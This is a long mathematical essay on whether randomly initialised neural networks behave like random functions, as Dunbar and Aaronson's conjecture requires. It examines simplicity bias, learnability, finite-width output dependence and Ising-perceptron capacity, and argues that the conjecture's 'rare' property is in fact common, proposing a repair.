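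They found the same bias in a language model. They gave GPT-2, a 2019 model, new random weights, had it generate 100 tokens (word fragments), and repeated this 1,000 times. The sequences were fairly compressible with GPT-2's usual GELU activations, more so with ReLU, and less so with tanh or sine. In their simpler networks, residual connections also reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels for every activation function. Modern language models use residual connections throughout, so an untrained one is likely to be a highly structured baseline.

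Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. With random weights, it produced pictures that looked like white noise. They could train it, but they found it practically useless. This strengthens the objection, because a preference for simple functions seems to be part of why networks work.

### Learning a random network from examples

Learnability is another test of how random a function is. If we see a random function's outputs on a million inputs, we can still only guess its outputs on other inputs, because they are independent of the ones we saw. An algorithm that predicts new outputs better than guessing therefore distinguishes the function from a random one.

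Random networks of constant depth fail this test. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) proves that for any fixed depth and any target error ε, some algorithm learns a random network to within an average error of ε, in polynomial time and from a polynomial number of examples. The result requires wide enough layers and a Lipschitz activation function, meaning one whose slope never exceeds some limit. ReLU, the shifted ReLU and tanh all qualify, so an activation function with zero mean does not help a shallow network pass the test. The algorithm can be ordinary gradient descent on another ReLU network.

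The proof replaces each activation function with the first few terms of its Hermite series. If every replacement has degree q, a network with ℓ layers becomes a polynomial of degree q^(ℓ−1), because each hidden layer multiplies the degree by q. When each activation function has a mean square of 1, the average error is at most

14(L + 1)³ / q^(1/2^(ℓ−1)).

A polynomial of fixed degree D in n variables has on the order of n^D coefficients. Once an algorithm has estimated these from examples, it can predict the output on all the exponentially many other inputs.

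These polynomials are far too large to be useful in practice. For tanh with ε = 0.1, the bound gives a degree of about six million with one hidden layer and about 10^27 with two. Some smooth activation functions need much lower degrees, but those degrees also grow exponentially with depth. The theorem is therefore not useful when depth increases with n.

It also doesn't settle whether a learner can capture rare behaviour, because the error is averaged over inputs and the learner could be wrong on every member of a small enough set. The input distribution must also be fixed before the network is drawn. Daniely and Vardi had earlier shown that learning is hard if an adversary can choose the inputs after seeing the network.

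### Depth makes learning harder

Some results for deep networks point in the opposite direction. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2019) studies random networks whose activation function returns only the sign of its input. Such networks separate similar inputs quickly. The correlation between two inputs of length 1,000 that differ in one place falls below a half after four layers, compared with 42 for tanh networks.

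Das and colleagues turn this into a limit on statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm can query only the average of some function of the input and the label, not individual examples, and each answer is correct to within a chosen tolerance. Gradient descent fits this description because each step needs only an average gradient.

Suppose the algorithm tests a fixed guess by querying the guess's correlation with the network. Averaged over random networks, the square of this correlation depends only on how the network's outputs on pairs of inputs are correlated. In a network with h layers, these output correlations are exponentially small in h, so nearly every query returns an answer close to zero and reveals almost nothing. To beat guessing by a constant margin, the algorithm needs either exponentially many queries in h or a tolerance that is exponentially small in h.

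Das and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, the same result for ReLU networks in which each layer's outputs are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The rescaled ReLU is the shifted ReLU multiplied by a constant. In *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks*, Agarwal, Awasthi and Kale (2020) extended the hardness result to a large class of activation functions with mean 0 and variance 1. They also proved that correlations in infinitely wide networks with such activations shrink exponentially with depth, five years before Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem.

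Experiments suggest that deep random networks are hard to learn. Das and colleagues drew random "teacher" networks with 512 inputs, 50 neurons per layer and between 2 and 20 layers, and trained "student" networks on 10 million labelled examples from each. The students were given the teacher's architecture but not its weights. Their accuracy was nearly perfect for shallow teachers but no better than chance for deep ones, whether the teacher used sign, ReLU or sigmoid activations. Making the students wider or deeper did not help. But Das and colleagues had rescaled every layer of the teacher, because deep networks became trivially easy to learn without this.

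### The reply, and what it covers

Defenders of random networks can reply that these networks are simple only in particular settings, a view Dunbar and Aaronson hold. They cite work by De Palma, Hanin, Teney and their co-authors as evidence that ReLU networks favour simple functions, and say that this agrees with their own theorem, which excludes ReLU.

De Palma and colleagues' own formulas support the reply. Their theorems hold for any activation function, but both distances depend on how fast similar inputs move apart. For a network with L hidden layers and no biases, the distance to the nearest different answer is √(n/(2π s^L ln n)) and the heuristic number of random flips is n/(4s^L), where s is the slope of the correlation map at 1. For ReLU, s is 1, so depth makes no difference. For tanh, s is 1.18, and with n = 1,000 the distance to the nearest different answer falls to a single flip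 after about 19 hidden layers. The number of random flips falls to two, as for a random function, after about 30. These figures are extrapolations, since the theorems keep the depth fixed while n grows.

A shifted-ReLU network differs from an ordinary random ReLU network only in its biases. Subtracting a constant from every activation has the same effect as giving each neuron in the next layer a bias equal to minus that constant times the sum of its incoming weights. These biases cancel the contribution that all inputs share, whereas independent random biases add to it. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem does not cover the shifted ReLU's biases, because it requires biases that are still random once the weights are known. So the finding that ReLU networks are simple applies to networks whose weights and biases are drawn in the usual way.

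The table shows which results apply to the tanh networks of depth about log n in Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture.

| Result | Activation functions | Depth | Covers zero-mean networks of depth about log n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma and colleagues: many flips needed | Any, but the lower bounds above are for ReLU | Constant | No |
| Hanin and Rolnick: few linear pieces | ReLU | Constant or growing, if small relative to width | No |
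| Teney and colleagues: complexity of random functions | ReLU, GELU, tanh, sine and others | Various, in simulations | Only as a trend, with tanh growing more complex |
| Daniely and colleagues: learnable | Any Lipschitz function, including ReLU and tanh | Constant | No |
| Das and colleagues: hard to learn | Sign (conjectured for rescaled ReLU) | Growing | Yes for sign, but with only a polynomial bound |
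| Agarwal and colleagues: hard to learn | A large class with zero mean | Growing | Yes, but with only a polynomial bound |
| Dunbar and Aaronson: nearly independent outputs | Any nonlinear function with zero mean | Growing | Yes, if the network is wide enough |

None of the simplicity results covers the proposed baseline. The hardness results do, but they are weak here because the baseline's depth is proportional to log n. At that depth, a bound exponential in depth is only polynomial in n, so it does not rule out a polynomial-time learner. Learning becomes provably infeasible for statistical query algorithms only when depth grows faster than log n.

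Some structure remains. Das and colleagues show that a linear function, the product of the weight matrices without the sign functions, has a correlation of about 0.8^h with a sign network of h layers. The correlation map gives a similar result for wide tanh networks, where a linear function of the inputs accounts for a share of the output's variance equal to about 0.93 raised to the number of hidden layers. That share is about half after ten hidden layers and about one part in 10,000 after 130, which is the depth at which the correlation between the most similar inputs falls below 1/1,000 when n = 1,000.

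About two million random inputs, out of 2^1000, would be enough to detect a linear share of one part in 10,000. Whatever the constant in front of log n, the linear share is still one over some power of n, so a polynomial number of examples is enough to detect it. A tanh network of this depth is therefore never pseudorandom in the cryptographic sense. The conjecture does not need it to be, as long as networks that never give an all-negative output are rare.

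## How independent the outputs are at finite width

The correlation map g describes an infinitely wide network, so it replaces the average over a layer's n neurons with its expected value. Lee and colleagues took the layers to infinite width one at a time, so each average had converged to its expected value before the next layer used it. In a network of finite width, each average differs slightly from its expected value, and the same error affects every output.

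### The shared last hidden layer

As noted earlier, a network's output coordinates are independent Gaussians once we fix all the weights before the last layer. Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, build their proofs on this fact. In each coordinate, the outputs on inputs x and y then have covariance

Ĝ(x, y) = (C/n) · Σⱼ σ(zⱼ(x)) σ(zⱼ(y)),

where zⱼ is the preactivation of neuron j in the last hidden layer. The same Ĝ applies to every output coordinate. If a network happens to have Ĝ(x, x) = 1.1, all its outputs on x tend to be a little larger than usual, so a large first output makes a large second output more likely.

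Ĝ is an average of n terms, so it typically differs from its expected value by about 1/√n. If the activation function has zero mean and the two inputs have uncorrelated preactivations, each term has mean 0 and, after multiplication by C, variance exactly 1. The standard deviation of Ĝ(x, y) is then 1/√n for any such activation function, or about 0.03 when n = 1,000.

Depth does not remove this error, because every layer adds a new one. A tanh layer keeps about 93% of a small correlation and adds a random amount with variance 1/n, so in a deep network the variance settles at about

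1/(n(1 − 0.93²)) ≈ 7.5/n.

For n = 1,000, that is a typical correlation of 0.09 in either direction. The layer counts given earlier for infinite width therefore describe an average over networks. That average falls below 1/1,000, but in an individual tanh network of this width, the correlation between two inputs stays around ±0.09 however many layers it has. Two random inputs start with a typical correlation of only 0.03, so the network makes them more alike or more opposed. With the shifted ReLU, the typical correlation is lower, about 0.05.

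### The 1/n correction

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin calculate the effect on the distribution of the outputs in their textbook, *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021). Dunbar and Aaronson quote the result for any set of inputs. For a single input and m outputs, with S = z₁² + … + zₘ², it says that the probability density is proportional to

exp( −S / (2(1 + H/n)) + J·S²/(8n) + O(1/n²) ).

H and J are numbers that depend on the activation function and the depth. Without them, this is the density of m independent standard Gaussians. H only changes the variance of each output. J makes the outputs dependent, because S² contains products such as z₁²z₂².

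The J term comes from the shared hidden layer. If Ĝ(x, x) = 1 + δ, the exponent given δ is −S/(2(1 + δ)), which is roughly −S/2 + δS/2. If δ is Gaussian with variance J/n, the average of exp(δS/2) is exp(J·S²/(8n)). The other terms of order 1/n only change the coefficient of S, and H absorbs them. Although δ is of size 1/√n, the correction is of size 1/n, because δ is positive about as often as it is negative and its first-order effects cancel in the average over networks.

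With one hidden layer, J equals E[σ(z)⁴]/E[σ(z)²]² − 1, which is 0.63 for tanh and 5 for ReLU. The covariance between z₁² and z₂² is J/n, so it is less than 0.001 for two outputs of a tanh network of width 1,000.

### Depth relative to width

In a ReLU network, each hidden layer multiplies Ĝ(x, x) by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. After ℓ − 1 hidden layers its variance is

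(1 + 5/n)^(ℓ−1) − 1,

which is about 5ℓ/n as long as ℓ is much smaller than n. With n = 1,000, this comes to 0.1 for 20 layers and about 145 for 1,000 layers, where the size of the output is wildly unpredictable. What matters is the ratio ℓ/n, and in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* this ratio sets the relative size of successive terms in the expansion. When it is small, the formula above is accurate without the O(1/n²) terms. When it isn't, the omitted terms matter too.

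The ratio matters less for Dunbar and Aaronson's tanh networks. A tanh layer passes on only about 46% of a small error in Ĝ(x, x), so J settles at about 0.8 instead of growing with depth. The ratio does affect the gap between nearly identical inputs. This gap grows by about 18% per layer on average, but each layer's growth factor has a relative variance of about 3.7/n, and these variances add up. At width 1,000, the gap after 38 layers is typically off by a bit under 40%, so it reaches a given size about two layers early or late.

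Another reason Dunbar and Aaronson need exponential width is that they want the outputs to be within exp(−Ω(ℓ)) of independent, an error that shrinks exponentially with depth. The infinite-width correlations shrink that fast, but the finite-width correction, of order 1/n, does so only if the width n grows exponentially with ℓ. For tanh, the average correlation eventually falls by 7% per layer, so the width has to double roughly every ten layers for the correction to shrink at the same rate. Equivalently, the depth is proportional to log n, as in their conjecture. They give this scaling in a footnote, assuming the O(1/n²) terms stay small.

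### Why circuits do better

A random reversible circuit has no such source of error. Each random gate is a step in a random walk among permutations, and every step brings the walk closer to the uniform distribution. *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (2024) proves that for a circuit on b bits and any q different inputs, a number of gates proportional to

b²q · (bq + log(1/ε))

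brings the joint distribution of the outputs within ε of what a random permutation would give. A fixed number of extra gates therefore divides the error by a constant, and a circuit of polynomial size can reach an exponentially small error. Gay and colleagues, whom Dunbar and Aaronson cite for this, need fewer layers.

A network's error falls only in proportion to 1/n, where n is its width. To reduce a moderate error to 10^−30, a circuit needs about 70b²q additional gates, up to a constant, while a network needs a width of around 10^30.

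Dunbar and Aaronson say that exponentially small dependence "may require exponentially large width". A calculation with four signs, from two inputs and two output coordinates, shows that it does, whatever the depth. If the correlation between the inputs in a particular network is k, their output signs agree in a given coordinate with probability 1/2 + arcsin(k)/π. Both coordinates have the same k, so if k averages zero over networks, the signs agree in both with probability about 1/4 plus the variance of k divided by π². Independent signs would agree in both with probability 1/4. For a deep tanh network of width n, the excess is about 0.76/n. For any zero-mean activation it is at least about 0.1/n, because the last hidden layer alone contributes a variance of 1/n.

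### As many outputs as neurons

Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem applies to a fixed set of inputs. A corollary gives the exponentially small error in total variation. In the proof, Dunbar and Aaronson treat the correction in the exponent as one small number, but that number multiplies sums over all n outputs. When m = n, S is about n, so the term J·S²/(8n) is about J·n/8. Most of this cancels against H and the normalising constant, but the remainder is of order 1, not 1/n.

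The failure occurs even with a single input. The mean square of n independent standard Gaussians has variance 2/n, while the mean square of a deep tanh network's n outputs has variance 2.8/n, because the shared Ĝ(x, x) adds 0.8/n. Widening the network shrinks both variances by the same factor, so the total variation distance never falls below about 8%.

Multiplying a network's outputs on two inputs, x and y, coordinate by coordinate gives n products. If the outputs were independent, the sum of these products would exceed 1.56√n in absolute value about 12% of the time. In a deep, wide tanh network, it does so about 59% of the time, because the same small correlation shifts all n products in the same direction.

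The corollary is therefore true for a fixed number of outputs but false for all n outputs taken together, which is the case Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture concerns. With ten outputs and a width of 1,000, the same test on two inputs gives a gap of only about 2%.

Li and Woodruff (2021), in *The Product of Gaussian Matrices is Close to Gaussian*, worked out how wide a network has to be when it has no activation functions, so that it only multiplies random matrices. Orthogonal inputs stay uncorrelated in such a network at infinite width, which means that any dependence comes from the finite width. For q orthogonal inputs and m outputs, they prove that

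- the total variation distance from independent Gaussians is at most a constant times √(qm/n) for each hidden layer;
- for a fixed number of layers, the distance is at least 2/3 if n is below a constant times max(q, m)^(1/2) · min(q, m)^(3/2).

If q and m are equal, the width has to grow as m². If m = n, the second bound applies once the number of inputs exceeds a constant times n^(1/3). Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem excludes linear networks, but the outputs of a nonlinear network also share a last hidden layer.

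### All 2^n inputs

Dunbar and Aaronson's property refers to every input made of −1s and +1s, and the outputs on that many inputs cannot be jointly close to independent. For example, a network with n = 20, 60 layers and 20 outputs has 24,000 weights, but its outputs on all 2^20 inputs form a list of about 21 million numbers. With tanh or ReLU activations, the lists that 24,000 weights can produce have zero volume in 21-million-dimensional space, so a list of independent Gaussians falls among them with probability 0. The total variation distance between the network's outputs and independent Gaussians is therefore 1, the largest possible value. The same limit applies to random circuits of polynomial size.

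Infinite width would remove this obstacle, but a depth of order log n would still be too small. *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean* (2018) shows that when the distance between two such Gaussians is small, it is within a constant factor of the square root of a sum of squared eigenvalues, which measure how much their covariances differ. If q inputs all have correlation k with one another, and the network has m outputs, the distance is about q·k·√m. With q = 2^n, k would have to be well below 2^−n to keep the distance small. If the correlation falls by 7% per layer, that takes about ten layers for every input bit.

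The theorem thus shows that a few outputs on a few inputs are nearly independent. Any estimate of how often a network never gives an all-negative output has to start from this result, which is weaker than full independence.

### Proved rates

Several papers have proved bounds without an expansion in powers of 1/n. Favaro and colleagues showed that, for a single output on a single input, the distance to a Gaussian shrinks exactly as 1/n. For several inputs or outputs, they proved a slower rate of 1/√n in the convex distance, which compares probabilities only for convex sets of outputs. They conjectured that the true rate was also 1/n. *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* (Celli and Peccati, 2025) proved this rate in total variation, a stricter measure. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) then let the depth grow with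 the width.

| Result | Distance | Inputs and outputs | Number of hidden layers | Upper bound, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favaro and colleagues | Total variation | One input, one output | Fixed | 1/n, with a matching lower bound |
| Favaro and colleagues | Convex | q inputs, m outputs | Fixed | (qm)^(65/24) / √n |
| Celli and Peccati | Total variation | Fixed numbers of both | Fixed | 1/n |
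| Celli | Convex | q inputs, one output | Fixed | 1/√n, with a factor of at least q^(q+6) |
| Celli | Convex | Fixed number of inputs, one output | Up to nearly (½ log₂ n)^(1/3) | A small negative power of n |
| Li and Woodruff | Total variation | q orthogonal inputs, m outputs | Any, without activation functions | √(qm/n) per hidden layer |

Celli and Peccati's result is the closest to Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem. For networks without biases, it requires a continuous, non-polynomial activation function, such as tanh or the shifted ReLU, and inputs with no two proportional to each other. So for a fixed depth and fixed numbers of inputs and outputs, the 1/n correction is proven without relying on the expansion.

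Celli and Peccati's bound is for fixed inputs, and its constant depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Two neighbouring inputs of length n have a correlation of 1 − 2/n, so in the first layer that eigenvalue is only 2/n, which tends to 0 as n grows. The theorem therefore doesn't cover neighbouring inputs when their length grows together with the width.

The bounds on how the error depends on the number of outputs are weak. Without its constant, Favaro and colleagues' bound is below 1 only if qm is less than about n^0.18, which is 13 for a width of a million. They call the exponent 65/24 an artefact of their method, so the true dependence may be much milder. The calculation for m = n shows that some dependence is unavoidable. They also bound the distance for the whole function at once, at a rate of n^(−1/8), but only for inputs of a fixed dimension, whereas Dunbar and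 Aaronson's inputs have n dimensions.

Celli's is the only bound in the table that covers growing depth with general activation functions, and it allows very little depth. Taken literally, it allows two hidden layers at a width of a million, and three only at widths above 2^54, about 10^16. It also assumes random biases, whereas Dunbar and Aaronson set biases to zero. Celli gets much better results in special cases. For linear networks without biases, for example, the bound is of order √(ℓ/n), so the depth can grow almost as fast as the width.

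Some of this work also covers non-Gaussian weights. Celli requires only that the weights are independent, identically distributed and have enough finite moments. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) handles such weights by comparing each layer with one that has Gaussian weights of the same variance. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes simulations of sigmoid networks with three hidden layers, widths from 16 to 8,192 and mostly Laplace-distributed weights, which produce extreme values more often than Gaussian ones. The distance to the Gaussian limit fell as width increased, but each network had a single output, so the simulations did not test whether output coordinates depend on one another.

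None of these theorems covers the network in the conjecture, a tanh network without biases whose depth is proportional to log n. For that network, Dunbar and Aaronson have only the first-order expansion, without a bound on the omitted terms. The layer-by-layer estimates above suggest that they are right for a few inputs and outputs, since the variance of the errors in Ĝ stays at order 1/n instead of accumulating across layers. But those estimates also assume that the errors are small enough for each layer to act on them linearly.

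## Whether the proposed rare property is rare

Nearly independent outputs are of little use if the property to be explained is common. In their draft of August 2025, Dunbar and Aaronson proposed as their rare property that some set of inputs never gives an all-negative output. They didn't say which inputs or how many outputs, and gave no estimate of how rare it is. Their later paper fixes both numbers in a formal conjecture about tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, n neurons in every hidden layer, independent Gaussian weights and depth proportional to log n. A network has the property if none of the 2^n inputs made of −1s and +1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. The conjecture is that a polynomial-time verifier exists such that

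- for every network with the property, some advice string of polynomial length makes the verifier accept;
- for 99% of random networks, no advice string makes the verifier accept.

Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about whether this is true. They offer it as the correct analogue of the Alignment Research Center's conjecture about circuits.

### One expected exception

Dunbar and Aaronson do not calculate how often the property holds, so the count that follows is not theirs. On any one input, the n outputs are all negative with probability 2^−n. There are 2^n inputs, so the expected number of all-negative outputs is exactly one. A random function therefore has the property with probability

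(1 − 2^−n)^(2^n) ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%.

The opening example, with four inputs and four tested outputs, was a case of this. The absence of an all-negative output was unremarkable there too.

Even in the ideal case, the inputs are not all independent, because the conjecture includes the opposite pairs, x and −x, that Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem excludes. If a tanh network's output on x is all positive, its output on −x is all negative, so each pair can break the property in two ways, with total probability 2 · 2^−n. There are only 2^(n−1) pairs, so the expected number of offending pairs is still one, and the chance of none is still about 1/e. For n = 4, the chance is (7/8)^8, or 34%, compared with 36% for sixteen independent inputs.

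A probability of 37% contradicts the conjecture. The verifier has to accept every network that has the property, given the right advice, so at least 37% of random networks would have advice that works, but the second condition allows only 1%.

The contradiction disappears if the 99% refers only to networks that lack the property. But more than a third of networks would still have the property by luck, so there would be no coincidence to explain. The verifier would also need a short reason for each of those networks that applied to almost none of the networks without the property.

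### The Ising perceptron

The 37% figure is for a random function. Real networks have the property more often. This is clearest in the one-layer case, because mathematicians have studied it for decades under another name.

The Ising perceptron is a model of memory in a single neuron with n weights, each −1 or +1. The neuron stores a set of random patterns if its weighted sum is positive on every one of them. Its capacity is the largest number of patterns that some choice of weights can store, divided by n. In a one-layer network, the input x takes the place of the neuron's weights, and each output's row of Gaussian weights takes the place of a pattern. Up to a reversal of sign, some input makes all n outputs negative exactly when an Ising perceptron can store n patterns, a ratio of one pattern per weight.

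In 1989, Krauth and Mézard used a non-rigorous method from physics to predict that the capacity is about 0.833. If they were right, n patterns exceed the capacity, and almost every large one-layer network has Dunbar and Aaronson's property.

The prediction has taken a long time to prove. Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, showed that the capacity is at least the predicted value with positive probability, provided that an explicit function has its maximum where computer plots suggest. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, proved the matching upper bound under a similar condition on a function of two variables. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, claims to have verified both conditions with computer arithmetic that tracks its rounding errors, which puts the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.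 He notes that nobody has yet independently reproduced or peer reviewed the work.

The comparison with networks needs only a capacity below 1, and that bound doesn't depend on any numerical condition. Huang cites a rigorous upper bound of 0.847. Kim and Roche, and separately Talagrand, had proved a weaker result in the 1990s. *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* (Xu, 2019) states this result in terms of covering a cube. Each pattern rules out the half of the cube's corners where the weighted sum has the wrong sign. If the patterns are made of −1s and +1s, there is a fixed fraction below 1 such that this fraction of n patterns rules out every corner with probability at least 1 − e^(−cn), for some constant c > 0.

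The expected number of solutions does not show this. As Huang points out, it falls to one only when the ratio reaches 1, well above the true capacity, because a small minority of networks have enormous numbers of solutions and pull up the average. He traces this to the one-sided constraints, which make the solutions cluster around a centre that varies from one draw to the next. The symmetric version of the model, where each weighted sum has to be small in absolute value, has no such centre, and the expected number of solutions often gives the right capacity.

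### Every depth

Deeper networks have the same problem, because their outputs also share one set of activations. The following argument uses only the last layer and is short enough to check by hand. It is not from any of these papers.

Let a₁, …, aₙ be the activations of the last hidden layer on some input. Output i is zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ aⱼ, where each weight has variance C/n. For every hidden neuron j, add up its weights to all n outputs and call the total Sⱼ. Then define

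Q = (S₁² + S₂² + … + Sₙ²) / (Cn).

Each Sⱼ is a sum of n independent Gaussians and has variance C, so Q is close to 1 in almost every wide network. At n = 1,000, Q typically differs from 1 by about 0.045.

If all n outputs on this input are negative, they add up to about −0.798n standard deviations, because a Gaussian known to be negative averages −0.798 standard deviations. Their sum is also Σⱼ Sⱼaⱼ. For it to be this negative, the list of totals S must have a large negative component along the list of activations a, which adds 0.798², or 0.637, to Q. The condition doesn't affect the other n − 1 directions, which still contribute about 1. A network with an all-negative output therefore nearly always has Q close to 1.64, a value that random networks almost never have.

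To turn this into a bound, we can split the networks that have an all-negative output into those with Q above 1.3 and those with Q at most 1.3. The first case has probability at most e^(−0.019n). For the second, we add up a contribution from each of the 2^n inputs, which is 2^−n times the probability that Q is at most 1.3 given an all-negative output. The sum equals that conditional probability, which is about e^(−0.022n). Both bounds shrink to zero as n grows.

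At n = 100, at most about 5% of random networks have an all-negative output. At n = 1,000, fewer than one in 100 million do. These bounds don't depend on the activation function or the number of layers, so they apply to tanh networks of depth log n. The supposedly rare property therefore holds in nearly every large random network, so the conjecture as written is false.

The expected number can still be exactly one because the exceptions have so many all-negative outputs. At n = 1,000, Q exceeds 1.64 in about one network in 10^33, and these networks account for roughly half of the average, so they must average on the order of 10^33 all-negative outputs each.

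The share of sign patterns that a network never produces also shows how far it is from a random function. Reversing the signs of all the weights into one output reverses that output on every input, and the new network is exactly as probable as the old one. Every sign pattern is therefore equally likely to be missed, so the probability that a random network never produces n negatives equals the average share of the 2^n patterns that such a network misses. A random function misses 37% of them and a permutation misses none. A wide random network with as many outputs as neurons misses almost all of them, because many of its 2^n inputs produce the same pattern.

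A wider last hidden layer would weaken the effect. With N neurons in that layer and n outputs, an all-negative output raises Q by only 0.637n/N, while Q already varies by about √(2/N). The shift is negligible compared with this variation once N is much larger than n². But the probability would then only fall back towards 37%, still far above 1%.

### Half as many tested outputs

The error is in the number of tested outputs. In the circuit conjecture, the expected number of inputs that break the property is 2^n rather than one. The Alignment Research Center's abandoned second version had the same margin. That version failed because its networks collapsed to constant functions, which deep tanh networks do not do.

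The simplest repair is therefore to keep Dunbar and Aaronson's network and test only m = n/2 of its outputs. The property becomes that no input in {−1, 1}^n makes the first n/2 outputs all negative. The expected number of inputs that do so is 2^n · 2^(−n/2) = 2^(n/2), and a random function has the property with probability about

exp(−2^(n/2)).

The property counts as an outrageous coincidence only if the chance that a random network has it is much smaller than one divided by the number of networks, as in the test for circuits. Real-valued weights would make the number of networks infinite, and a verifier could not read them anyway, so suppose that each weight is stored in 16 bits. A network with 100 layers of n neurons then has 1,600n² bits. At n = 40 there are about 10^770,000 networks, but the chance is only about 10^−455,000, so we would expect many networks to have the property by luck.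 The chance falls below one divided by the number of networks at about n = 42. At n = 60 there are about 10^1,700,000 networks and the chance is about 10^−466,000,000. Making the depth proportional to log n changes these numbers only slightly, since the number of bits grows like a power of n while the exponent in the chance grows exponentially.

The shared last layer makes this estimate wrong too. Here Sⱼ is the same sum as before, but over only the weights to the n/2 tested outputs. If every Sⱼ were zero, the tested outputs would add up to zero on every input and could never all be negative. A calculation like the one for Q shows that the Sⱼ only need to be, overall, about a sixth of their usual size, which happens with probability around e^(−1.33n). At n = 60, that is about 10^−35, far larger than 10^−466,000,000.

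This matters less than it seems, because these networks have the property for an easily found reason. The verifier can add up the weights and accept any network whose totals are unusually small, without reading any advice. Bit-flipping circuits are the corresponding example in the original conjecture.

In a network with a typical last layer, the share of activation directions that make all n/2 tested outputs negative is about 2^(−0.545n), slightly less than the average of 2^(−0.5n). This estimate uses a formula for the spherical perceptron, a neuron whose weights can be any point on a sphere. The expected number of all-negative inputs therefore falls from 2^(0.5n) to 2^(0.455n). If the activations on different inputs were otherwise independent, the chance of the property would be about exp(−2^(0.455n)), which would drop below one divided by the number of networks at about n = 48 instead of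 n = 42.

Most of the difficulty is in establishing that condition, because earlier layers are shared as well, and an unusual weight matrix in any of them could push the activations close together. Each such accident would also be visible in the weights, but there may be many kinds.

| Tested outputs | Expected all-negative inputs | Chance of none, random function | Chance of none, random network of width n |
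|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1 | about 37% | tends to 100% |
| n/2 | 2^(n/2) | exp(−2^(n/2)) | at least about e^(−1.33n) |

The repaired conjecture also needs an upper limit on how often random networks have the property, since it contradicts itself if more than 1% of them do. For one layer, results on the Ising perceptron give such a limit. A ratio of 1/2 is below the capacity of 0.833, so an input that makes every output negative exists with probability tending to 1. This follows from Ding and Sun's lower bound and proofs that the transition at the capacity is sharp. It therefore depends on Ding and Sun's numerical condition, which Shmalo claims to have verified. Without that condition, the capacity is only known to be at least some positive constant, which might be smaller than 1/2.

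No such theorem exists for deeper networks. The usual method, Chebyshev's inequality, gave a bound of 2^−n for circuits, but it fails here because the last layer's fluctuations make the variance of the count exponentially larger than the square of its mean. It seems very likely that fewer than 1% of deep tanh networks have the repaired property, since the typical expected count is still exponentially large, but this has not been proved.

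### Could a search replace the advice?

A verifier could search for an all-negative input and accept the network whenever the search failed. It would accept every network with the property, because those networks have no such input. If the search succeeded in 99% of random networks, the conjecture would be trivially true, because the verifier would need no advice. The first version of the conjecture, for circuits, failed for the same kind of reason.

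Blind sampling is too slow to find an input with the forbidden output, because on average only one input in 2^(n/2) has it, or about one in 10^15 at n = 100. With the original m = n, blind sampling would be even slower, although the expected number of such inputs is so small that this hardly matters.

A verifier can also read the weights, which helps a great deal in a one-layer network. The verifier can set each input xⱼ to −1 if Sⱼ, the sum of the weights from that input to the tested outputs, is positive, and to +1 if Sⱼ is negative. This lowers the average of the tested outputs to about −1.13 standard deviations. At n = 100, this single input makes all 50 tested outputs negative in about one network in 3,000, and searching around it would raise the success rate. The first guess's chance of success still shrinks exponentially with n, so this method alone does not make the conjecture trivial.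 But it shows that 2^(n/2) greatly overstates the difficulty of the search, so a one-layer version of the conjecture would be a poor choice.

Depth makes the trick much weaker. The verifier can still compute which activations it needs in the last hidden layer, but it then has to find an input of −1s and +1s that produces them. It could use the part of the network that is linear in the inputs, but after 130 hidden tanh layers this part accounts for only about one ten-thousandth of the variance of the outputs. At n = 1,000, exploiting it would improve the initial odds of one in 2^500 by a factor of around 100. Changing one input value at a time and watching the outputs would not help much either, since at that depth the outputs on neighbouring inputs are almost unrelated.

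None of this rules out a cleverer algorithm. Finding an all-negative input in a random network is a search problem that nearly always has a solution, and such problems are sometimes easy. The Alignment Research Center thinks its conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason. A fast search algorithm would be an unsatisfying reason for the conjecture to be true. Testing more outputs would remedy this by making all-negative inputs rarer, but the number of outputs must stay below the point at which those inputs typically disappear, which for one layer is 0.833n.

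### Hardness in the worst case

The circuit conjecture is interesting in large part because deciding the property is coNP-hard. If the property were easy to decide for every circuit, the verifier would be unnecessary. The Alignment Research Center's proof of hardness builds a reversible circuit, so it does not apply directly to networks, but a similar construction does.

Start with a logical formula made of M clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. Deciding whether some assignment satisfies such a formula is a standard NP-complete problem. Let the network's inputs represent the variables, with +1 for true and −1 for false, and reserve one further input, x₁, as a substitute for the missing biases. When x₁ = 1, a neuron can test a clause with conditions u, v and w by computing

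u + v + w + 2x₁,

which is −1 if all three are false and at least 1 otherwise. Large weights push tanh close to −1 or +1, so the neuron passes on a clean answer. A neuron in the next layer combines the answers c₁, …, c_M by computing

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_M − (M − 1)x₁,

which is about 1 if every clause holds and about −1 or less if any fails.

Let one tested output be the negative of this result, let another be −x₁, and let each remaining tested output copy one of these two. Extra layers that pass the signs along can bring the network to the required depth, and unused inputs can bring it to the required width. When x₁ = −1, the output −x₁ is positive, so the tested outputs are not all negative. When x₁ = 1, they are all negative exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. The network therefore has the property exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

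This makes the property coNP-hard for tanh networks without biases, whether one tests n outputs or n/2. The construction also still works after small changes to the weights. This matters because any single set of real-valued weights has probability zero under a Gaussian distribution, but the set of networks close to this one has a tiny positive probability. As with circuits, the repaired conjecture would imply that NP equals coNP if the verifier had to reject every network that lacks the property instead of 99% of them.

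## What a random baseline says about trained networks

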